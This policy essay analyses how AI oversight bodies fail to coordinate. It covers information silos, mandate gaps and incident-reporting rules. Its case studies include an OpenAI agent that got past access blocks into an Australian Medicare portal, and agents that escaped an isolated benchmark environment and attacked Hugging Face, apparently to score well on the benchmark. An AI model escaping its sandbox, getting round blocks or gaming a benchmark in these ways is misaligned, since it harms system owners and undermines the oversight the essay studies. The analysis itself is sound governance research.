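# Coordination failures among the bodies that oversee AI: developers, evaluators, auditors and regulators

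## Who checks advanced AI systems, and what it means for them to fail together

An advanced AI system is a general-purpose model, or a product built on one, whose abilities are at or near the best any company has reached. People use these systems to write software, answer medical questions and, increasingly, run *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: people may deliberately misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks; the system may do something nobody intended; thieves may steal the model or its users' data; and wide use may have slower social effects, such as addiction.

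No single organisation looks for all of this. The companies that train the models (*developers*) have their own safety staff, and outside testers, auditors, government institutes, regulators and intelligence agencies each look at some part of the rest. An *oversight body* is any organisation, public or private, that checks an AI system or its developer. One body can fail alone, through bad luck or bad work, but several can also fail together, when each does roughly what its job requires and a serious risk gets through anyway. Recognising a joint failure requires knowing who the bodies are and what each can do.

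### The bodies and their powers

As of late 2026, seven kinds of body check advanced AI systems. The examples in the last column come from the EU, the US and the UK, in that order.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Whom it must tell | Examples: EU / US / UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Potentially everything, including unreleased models and logs | Whatever management delegates to it | Its own management | Mistral / Anthropic / Google DeepMind |
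| Evaluator: tests a model's capabilities or behaviour from outside | The access its contract grants | Nothing | The developer that granted access | Giskard / METR / Apollo Research |
| Auditor: judges a developer's practices against stated criteria and gives an opinion | Records, policies and staff, as far as the contract allows | Nothing | Its client | TÜV SÜD / Schellman / BSI |
| Government testing institute | Models that developers submit by agreement | Nothing | The ministry above it | INESIA (France) / CAISSI / AI Security Institute |
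| AI regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Information, model access, recalls, fines | The European Commission, in the EU's case | AI Office / none at federal level / none |
| Sector regulator | How firms in its own sector use AI | Changes and penalties under that sector's law | Its government or parliament | European Central Bank / National Highway Traffic Safety Administration / Financial Conduct Authority |
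| Security agency | Threats and break-ins, much of it secret | Little, where developers are concerned | Its own government | ENISA / National Security Agency / National Cyber Security Centre |

Evaluators and auditors see what a developer agrees to show them. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessments take place under private contracts whose terms outsiders can rarely read, and the developer has a large say in when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The big companies can also "limit their access and dispense with their evaluations", according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

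The auditor row should be read with some caution, because its three firms certify how a company manages AI against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. This is much less thorough than what Brundage and colleagues call a *frontier AI audit*, in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. They grade such audits on four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. The best current practice is at the lowest level, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company tells it.

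The European Union has the only body in the table with legal powers designed for the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and order recalls, backed by penalties, according to AI Central's *Passing The Buck*. British ministers instead left AI to existing regulators. In January 2026 they asked 19 of them, including Ofcom (broadcasting and telecoms) and the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), for plans to handle AI within their present mandates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models but cannot order a developer to change anything.

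The US government's testing institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name matches a 29 September order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Developers submit models to it voluntarily, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the results, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

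An executive order of 2 June also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with strong hacking abilities. A developer may submit a model, which officials then test on classified benchmarks. If they designate it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The order expressly rules out treating this as a mandatory licence or preclearance (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House finished the framework in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but did not publish the text. Nolan's *Washington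 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes this as a source of discontent among smaller developers.

The American government can nonetheless stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That power comes from export law, and according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in using it. The United States has no federal regulator for AI as such. Congress went into its August recess without passing an AI statute, while California and Colorado enforced their own rules. In November, lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus to write safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

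For now, some oversight comes from a voluntary accord of 29 September between Trump and six AI companies. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent committee of its own board that receives both sets of reports and is accountable for fixing any problems. The signatories did not name a common auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard. AP noted that the administration has not said how it will monitor the promises.

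Very few entries in the "must tell" column are outside a body's own chain of command. Reporting thresholds, the conditions under which a law or policy requires a company to report an incident, add some duties, but most other disclosure is voluntary. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes *incident reporting*, a formal notice to a designated authority, from *information sharing*, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October makes a similar distinction. A developer first meets its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and may then choose to tell CAISSI and the NSA about an agent that escaped its controls or nearly did. National Law Review's *When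 the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the details.

### Why the work is divided

Having one body do all of this would be simpler, and in some fields one body does much of it. AP draws a comparison with the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the measurements and sets standards based on them. AI oversight has developed differently for four reasons, which do not all have the same implications.

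Expertise is the most obvious reason to divide oversight among several bodies. A developer's engineers know how the model was trained, a bank supervisor knows what a wrong payment does to a clearing system, and neither could quickly learn the other's work. Staffing is another reason. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees to do its part of the auditing, whereas CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year.

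Secrecy also matters, because fewer people should see model weights, unpatched software holes and intelligence about attackers. Stein and colleagues looked at nine American auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to company accounts, and split each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body only assesses the auditors. Based on this pattern, the paper recommends that governments test the internals of dangerous models themselves and leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public supervision. The study did not measure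 whether the regimes work, so it is better evidence of why the work is divided this way than of whether it should be.

It is hard for an overseer to be both independent and expert, because the people who know a system best usually work for the company that sells it. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", given how self-checking went in other industries. Private auditors are at most a partial solution. Stein and colleagues cite accounting research in which auditors with conflicts of interest did poor work. Public bodies, which they count among the more independent auditors, may be slower and less flexible.

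The last reason is that whoever controls the only checking body controls what everyone else learns. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. If CAISI had been the only testing institute, the public would have lost its source of government findings. But OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British AISI, and none found by CAISI, in the documents they published with new models. Proposals for a single authority have to address this risk.

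### What counts as a coordination failure

A *coordination failure* is a harm or risk that oversight bodies miss or leave unaddressed because of how they interact, even though at least one of them could have acted on what somebody knew or could have found out. A rough test is to imagine that every body kept the same staff, powers and motives, and only the connection between them changed. For example, one body might have passed on a message, been assigned a duty, or asked whether anyone actually ran a test. If somebody would then have caught the problem, coordination was at fault.

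Almost anything looks discoverable after an accident, so a fair reading of "could have found out" counts only what a body could have learned at the time, with the access it had and with reasonable effort.

People often use "coordination failure" for three other problems. One is weakness. If the only body that knows about a danger cannot act on it, and no other body could either, better communication would not help, and the remedy is more power or money. Weakness is easy to misdiagnose, though, because a body without powers may still have influence if it is well connected to bodies that have them. AISI has no more power to give orders than CAISI had, yet Transformer judged it more influential because it gives its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The comparison is loose, since AISI also has much more money. Transformer put its funding at almost six times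 CAISI's, and AP put it at about eight times. The two estimates differ mostly in whether they count a technology loan in CAISI's budget.

The decision to block Mythos and Fable is a borderline case. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, and CAISI's own parent department formally made the decision, yet the tests seem to have had little influence on it. But nobody has shown that a closer reading of the tests would have led to a different decision, or a better one. The case falls short of the definition because the missing connection between the tests and the decision caused no known harm.

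*Capture* is a different problem. A captured body has the facts and the power to act, but goes easy on the companies it oversees because it depends on them or sympathises with them. Improving its links to other bodies does not help, because it would still send them softened reports. The same event can raise concerns about both coordination and capture. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official gave "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department as the reason. By November, critics were telling AP that the new arrangement could lead to findings being "altered or muted" in deference to the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be true, because working closer to decision-makers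 could also expose the centre to more pressure from them. So far, the concern about capture is about what might happen, and AP did not report that anyone had altered a finding.

Finally, bodies may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with a new model. Officials worried about national security wanted a real review, others worried about slowing American companies down, and they settled on 30 days. Neither Mondaq nor Prairie Public reported that one side lacked a fact the other had. Anyone who thinks 30 days is too short is objecting to the officials' judgement, and better coordination would not have removed that objection.

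### Five forms

Coordination failures in AI oversight take five main forms. The examples are invented.

- Information silo: one body holds information that another needs and does not receive. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause discovers that a model can switch off its own logging, and a week later a bank supervisor who has heard nothing of it lets the model handle payments.
- Mandate gap: no body has both the duty and the power to deal with a matter. An agent still in training empties accounts at a foreign broker, where the financial regulator has no authority over the developer, while the AI regulator at home has authority only over models on the market.
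- Misplaced reliance: one body skips a check because it wrongly believes that another has made it. A developer drops its test for biological weapons knowledge because a government institute has the model that month, and the institute tests only for hacking.
- Common-cause failure: several checks fail together because they depend on the same thing. Three evaluators with three different sets of tests all clear a model, and all three reached it through a connection on which the developer had left a safety filter running that customers will not have.
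- Broken feedback loop: a finding does not lead to a decision, or the decision does not lead to a change, or nobody checks that the change worked. An auditor warns in March that one employee acting alone can copy a model's weights, the board notes the report, and next year's auditor finds the same hole.

Common-cause failure belongs here even if the three evaluators have never dealt with one another. Each evaluator's work looks sound when examined separately, so only someone who compared all three set-ups could notice the shared connection, and in the example nobody is assigned to compare them.

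*Overlap*, where two or more bodies are responsible for the same matter, is not on the list. It often helps, because a second reviewer can catch what the first missed. But it helps only if the bodies know who has reviewed what, and that is becoming harder to establish in the United States. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role government testing is supposed to play once the government also encourages the largest companies to build internal evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. If each of those three layers assumes that another has done the difficult tests, the country may have fewer checks than before despite having more reviewers.

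## Information that stays with the body that found it

A second reviewer can build on the first one's findings only if somebody shares them. An *information silo* exists when one body holds information that another needs and does not receive. Whether a case fits this definition depends on how one interprets "holds", "needs" and "receive".

A body *holds* information once its records contain it, even if none of its staff have looked. This happens in many AI cases, because agents produce far more logs than people can read. Another body *needs* the information if having it could change a decision that body has the duty or the power to make. It *receives* the information only when the people who make the decision get it in a usable form and early enough to affect the decision. So a body has not received a message that went to the wrong department, and a silo can exist between two offices of the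 same organisation.

A finding usually has to pass through seven steps before anybody deals with it:

1. Detect: someone at the first body notices the event or the test result.
2. Classify: they decide what it is, and whether it is serious enough to tell outsiders.
3. Notify: they send it to another body.
4. Receive: someone at the other body opens the message.
5. Understand: that person works out what it means, often by asking for more.
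6. Relay: they pass it to whoever has the duty or power to deal with it, possibly at a third body.
7. Act: somebody does something about it.

Real cases don't always follow this order, and technicians may start repairs before their superiors hear anything. But a finding lost at one step rarely reaches the next, so even a small risk at each step greatly reduces the chance of getting through them all. If, to use an invented figure, a finding had a 90% chance of getting through each step, independently of the others, it would have a 48% chance of getting through all seven (0.9⁷). Making one step perfect would only raise that to 53%. A reform of one step, such as a law on faster notification, can therefore have less effect than expected.

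### What stops a finding

When incidents go undetected, it is mostly because nobody is looking for them. Classifying them is hard because the same event can be a software flaw, a break-in or a sign that a model is unsafe. The label determines which department handles the event and which rules apply, and staff who want to avoid paperwork have some freedom to pick the label that requires the least.

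Most deliberate withholding happens at the notification step, and trade secrecy is one reason for it. In most countries, the law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that describes its training methods to an outsider without confidentiality terms may lose that protection. This makes safety findings harder to share, since explaining why a model did something often means explaining how the developer trained it and which internal tools it had.

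Non-disclosure agreements extend the developer's secrecy to the people it hires. An evaluator may be allowed to report a finding only to its client. If the client disagrees with the finding or does nothing, the evaluator has to either keep quiet or break the contract and probably lose access to the next model. Two evaluators under separate agreements may also each find half of the same problem and be unable to tell each other.

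Fear of liability also discourages companies from sharing what they know. A regulator, prosecutor or claimant could use a written account of an incident as evidence, so a company's lawyers have reason to keep it short and delay it until the facts are certain. Australia is trying to address this after the Medicare breach described below. A government review recommended exploring protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses, modelled on the country's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the same review told officials to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The threat of prosecution would give companies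 more reason to hide incidents, unless the protection for reporting were generous or the chance of getting caught were high.

Security classification mainly blocks information that comes from governments. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign group is trying to steal a developer's model weights but be unable to warn the developer without exposing its source. Under the American framework of August 2026, officials test models on classified benchmarks, so a developer whose staff lack clearances may learn that its model crossed a threshold but not which tasks led to that result.

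Even a sender who is willing to share may not know where to send the message, because the government has no single point of contact. If several agencies seem plausible, the sender picks one, and that agency may reasonably assume that the others also received the message.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on Australia's universal health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the site blocked some of its requests for information, the agent found a way to reach files behind the public pages. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

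Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, owned the portal. On 23 November its minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from these messages. The table compares that timeline with the seven steps. Its last two rows come from ministers' statements to the press.

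| Step | What happened | Date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (the event) | The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| Detect | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | by 12 August | 54 |
| Classify and notify | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Receive | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Understand | The team confirms that the security hole exists | 15 September | 4 |
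| Relay | The Prime Minister's office and the senior cyber and AI safety officials hear of it | 19 September | 4 |
| Understand, again | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 22 September | 3 |
| Act | The government has closed the portal and tells the public | by 24 September | 2 |

Press accounts give different dates for the break-in. An early version of the AP story, in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), put it on 18 July. The version in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) corrects this to 18 June. The remaining difference, between 18 and 19 June, is probably due to time zones, because at four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia it was still 18 June in the United States. The month matters more, because a July break-in would mean that OpenAI took 25 days to find it, less than half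 the real figure.

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of past agent activity that it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the break-in either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. The documents only establish that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. It may have known earlier, so detection took at most 54 days, and OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling anyone.

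OpenAI said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was sensible because the review had found activity on several Australian government websites. But the hole in the portal stayed open in the meantime, and a provisional warning would have taken OpenAI very little effort. OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than the one it chose. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman could easily have raised the breach at that meeting if he knew about it, and if he didn't, the information had not passed from OpenAI's security team to its own chief executive.

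No law required OpenAI to report the breach sooner. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents is currently up to the companies, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. OpenAI had apologised for the breach on 29 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

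The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that runs around the clock, but the team checked this inbox in a "daily sweep" and found the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Validation started on the following Monday.

The wording of the email may have slowed things further. OpenAI presented it as a notice about a "security vulnerability", and staff responded as people normally do to such notices, by checking that the vulnerability was real and starting to fix it. But the email also reported that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system. Services Australia could do little about that by itself. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute could have acted on it, but they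 heard four days after the technicians had confirmed the vulnerability. The dates fit this explanation but don't rule out ordinary slowness. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office had already rated the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations that the audit office addressed to it.

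Officials took longer to understand the incident than to pass on the news of it. According to Fortune, Gallagher told reporters that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. Only OpenAI had the agent's logs, so officials depended on the company to explain them. Even then, the news did not reach every body in a form it could use. After newspapers had widely reported the break-in, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics.

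If Australia had required developers to report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, the 29 days between discovery and report would have become three, and the 92 days between the break-in and the news reaching senior officials would have become 66. Even instant notification would have left 63 days, because a reporting deadline doesn't help when nobody has noticed the incident or read the report. Shortening the 54 days before discovery would take a duty to monitor agents while they run, or at least to search their logs soon afterwards. Shortening the nine days after the report would have taken a named recipient who had instructions about whom to tell next and did not wait for the technicians to finish.

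A deadline also needs a defined starting point, which could matter more here than the number of hours lawmakers tend to argue about. If the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a possible incident, OpenAI would have been late under almost any rule. If it runs from when the company has confirmed what happened, OpenAI could argue that it was still confirming in early September, and a 72-hour law might not have made it report any sooner.

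On paper, Australia's response covers the whole reporting chain. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review, and its *Terms of Reference* included reporting thresholds, pathways for reports, escalation inside government and the duties of AI companies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, and national standards due before then would settle how companies must notify the government. It published the recommendations without the findings behind them, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three delays the reviewers considered worst.

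The delays did little damage. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since made it public. The case is strong evidence of how slowly information travels, because the documents are so detailed, but much weaker evidence that slowness causes harm. A criminal group that found the same hole in June would have had about three months to use it, though the server held only statistics.

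### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a harder test for the concept than Medicare, where the delays could easily be blamed on immature institutions. In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had strong legal powers, decades of experience and engineers capable of understanding what Boeing might tell them.

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

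Boeing had designed MCAS to work at high speed and to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020), in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, found that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known. They approved the aircraft with a manual that did not explain MCAS and with no simulator training on it for pilots who already flew the older 737.

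So the FAA had the information, but it had not reached the people whose decisions depended on it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that Boeing had given the details in fragments to disconnected groups, which made it hard for anyone to recognise their combined significance. The panel thought that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would likely have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser. If that is right, this was a coordination failure. The panel made its judgement knowing about the crashes, so hindsight probably had some influence on it.

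Poor connections were only part of the problem. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), written by the committee's majority staff, describes a 2013 Boeing meeting at which employees suggested presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function. They noted that calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.

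A better channel would not have helped with people at Boeing who preferred not to use it. They needed a stronger duty to disclose, backed by penalties, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The failure inside the FAA was more clearly one of coordination. The inquiries gave no sign that the flight-test staff wanted to hide the change from colleagues, and the staff may well have assumed that everyone knew. A law requiring Boeing to "notify the FAA" would not have fixed this, just as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did not inform the people who coordinate Australia's cyber defence. A list of the decisions that depended on MCAS, with the name of the person making each one, would have helped.

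### The case against sharing everything

Even if silos do this much harm, there are three serious objections to having every body send all its information to every other body.

The more bodies hold a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the risk is 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten. When the secret is an unrepaired security hole, a leak can do damage within hours. The Australian Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between somebody detecting a vulnerability and somebody exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. He was arguing for new laws, but even if his figure is only roughly right, it is a reason to tell few people how a break-in worked and a stronger reason to tell the system's owner at once.

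Too many reports can be as bad as too few. If OpenAI had automatically forwarded one in every million of the runs it reviewed, governments would have received thousands of reports, most of them trivial, and the people reading them would have started to skim. The inbox at Services Australia may be an example of this problem, since an address that anybody can write to attracts many worthless tips, and checking it once a day is a reasonable way to cope. The risk of overload justifies reporting thresholds and a separate channel for developers, perhaps through a central hub that sorts reports and passes them on, but it does not justify the developer waiting a month to send a serious report.

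The third objection is that people speak less freely when they expect a regulator to read what they write. Engineers may stop recording doubts, and developers may give evaluators less access if every finding goes straight to the authorities. This objection is plausible, and it is the main argument for the protections that Australia is considering. But Okaz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. That is easy to say to a parliamentary committee after an incident, but it suggests that the developers do not expect such a duty to silence their own staff. Private candour can also be overrated. Internal messages later showed that Boeing employees were frank with each other about the 737 MAX, but the FAA staff who approved the aircraft did not know what those employees were saying.

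These objections support limits on how much detail a body shares, with whom, and what the recipient may do with it. They are much weaker against a short first notice that names the affected system, the date, the kind of event and a person to call. OpenAI could have sent one to Services Australia on 12 August, marked as unconfirmed, without revealing anything about how it trains its models. The main drawback is that recipients waste effort when a notice turns out to be wrong. The agency's technicians began checking on a Monday and had their answer on the Tuesday, so a false alarm would have taken up about two days of their work.

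## Matters that fall between mandates

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal had a natural recipient because Services Australia owned the website. Reports of other events have no natural recipient because the events fall into a *mandate gap*, where no body has both the duty and the power to act. An agency that has the power but no duty can leave the matter alone without neglecting its job, while one that has only the duty can do little more than record the problem.

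Lawyers were writing about such gaps long before advanced AI. In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, Jacob Gersen (2006) described how legislatures dividing a subject among agencies can create overlapping jurisdictions, or jurisdictions that "underlap" because the statutes leave part of the subject to no agency. Underlap can easily happen by accident, since each statute describes its subject for its own purposes and a new kind of event may match none of the descriptions.

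Matters can also go unattended when several agencies could claim them, though the reason is less obvious. William Buzbee's *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) compares this to a shared pasture, which herders overuse because the others bear most of the harm. Regulators neglect a shared problem because others would get most of the benefit of addressing it, and because it is hard to say who is to blame for doing nothing. Urban sprawl is one of his examples. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation would cost $10 million and prevent $30 million of harm, spread evenly over five countries. A regulator that investigated alone would spend $10 million to save its own country $6 million, so none of them investigates, even though the total benefit is three times the cost.

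Regulators also like attention, though, so a famous incident may attract more of them than are needed. Buzbee's theory therefore fits obscure problems better than well-known ones.

Even a single law can split oversight of one problem between regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and products that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If a Spanish firm builds an agent on an American model and the agent goes wrong, the fault might lie in the model, in the firm's additions or in how the two work together. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents complicate this division of authority and may delay intervention.

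### The Hugging Face attack under six sets of rules

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit security holes. OpenAI intended the test environment to be isolated from the internet, but an agent escaped through a previously unknown hole in a proxy that stored software packages, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Agents then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how to do well on the benchmark. More than 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

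The table compares the rules that might have required OpenAI to report this. It includes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect only on 1 January 2027, to show whether the newer law would have changed anything.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient can do | Hugging Face attack covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Demand information, test the model, order changes, impose fines | Disputed |
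| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The harms above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks | 5 days for cyberattacks; 2 to 15 days for other incidents | AI Office | As above | Yes, on its wording |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | Receive reports and pass them on; the Attorney General can sue for penalties | No, according to the state |
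| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Collect reports; the Attorney General can sue for penalties | Probably not |
| US securities rules (Form 8-K) | A cybersecurity incident at a listed company that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission and the public | Penalise poor disclosure, but not order changes to a model | No, neither company was listed |
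| US federal practice, July 2026 | No clear duty | None | Whichever agency the developer chose | Depends on the agency | No |

California and the EU treated the event differently. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. European Commission officials said that it had done so before the public knew (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)).

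The wording of SB 53 explains California's answer. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
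- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the law's item on deception could plausibly apply. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute excludes only evaluations that test whether models will deceive their developer. ExploitGym tests whether they can exploit security holes, so the attack is not excluded just because it began there. Somebody would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely escaped from it, and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.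 A developer deciding whether to report could easily argue that one of these was missing.

A threshold based on consequences is easy to apply, since people usually know whether somebody has been injured. But it makes reporting depend partly on which victim the agents happen to choose. If the same agents had used the same methods to break into a hospital and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, even though the event would have revealed almost the same thing about its models and test environment.

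The EU statute also defines a serious incident by its consequences, and according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), that definition arguably does not cover the attack either. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, expressly lists cyberattacks, whether or not anybody gets hurt. So the difference between the EU and California comes less from their laws than from this voluntary code.

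Meta did not sign the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, has named it among the companies that lost control of agents (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If Meta's agents carried out a similar attack, the code's five-day deadline would not bind the company, and it could argue that the statute required no report at all.

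It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to escaped test models at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. That exception fits this case poorly, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets up outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of one by accident. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two models was unreleased, so OpenAI's argument may be weaker for the other.

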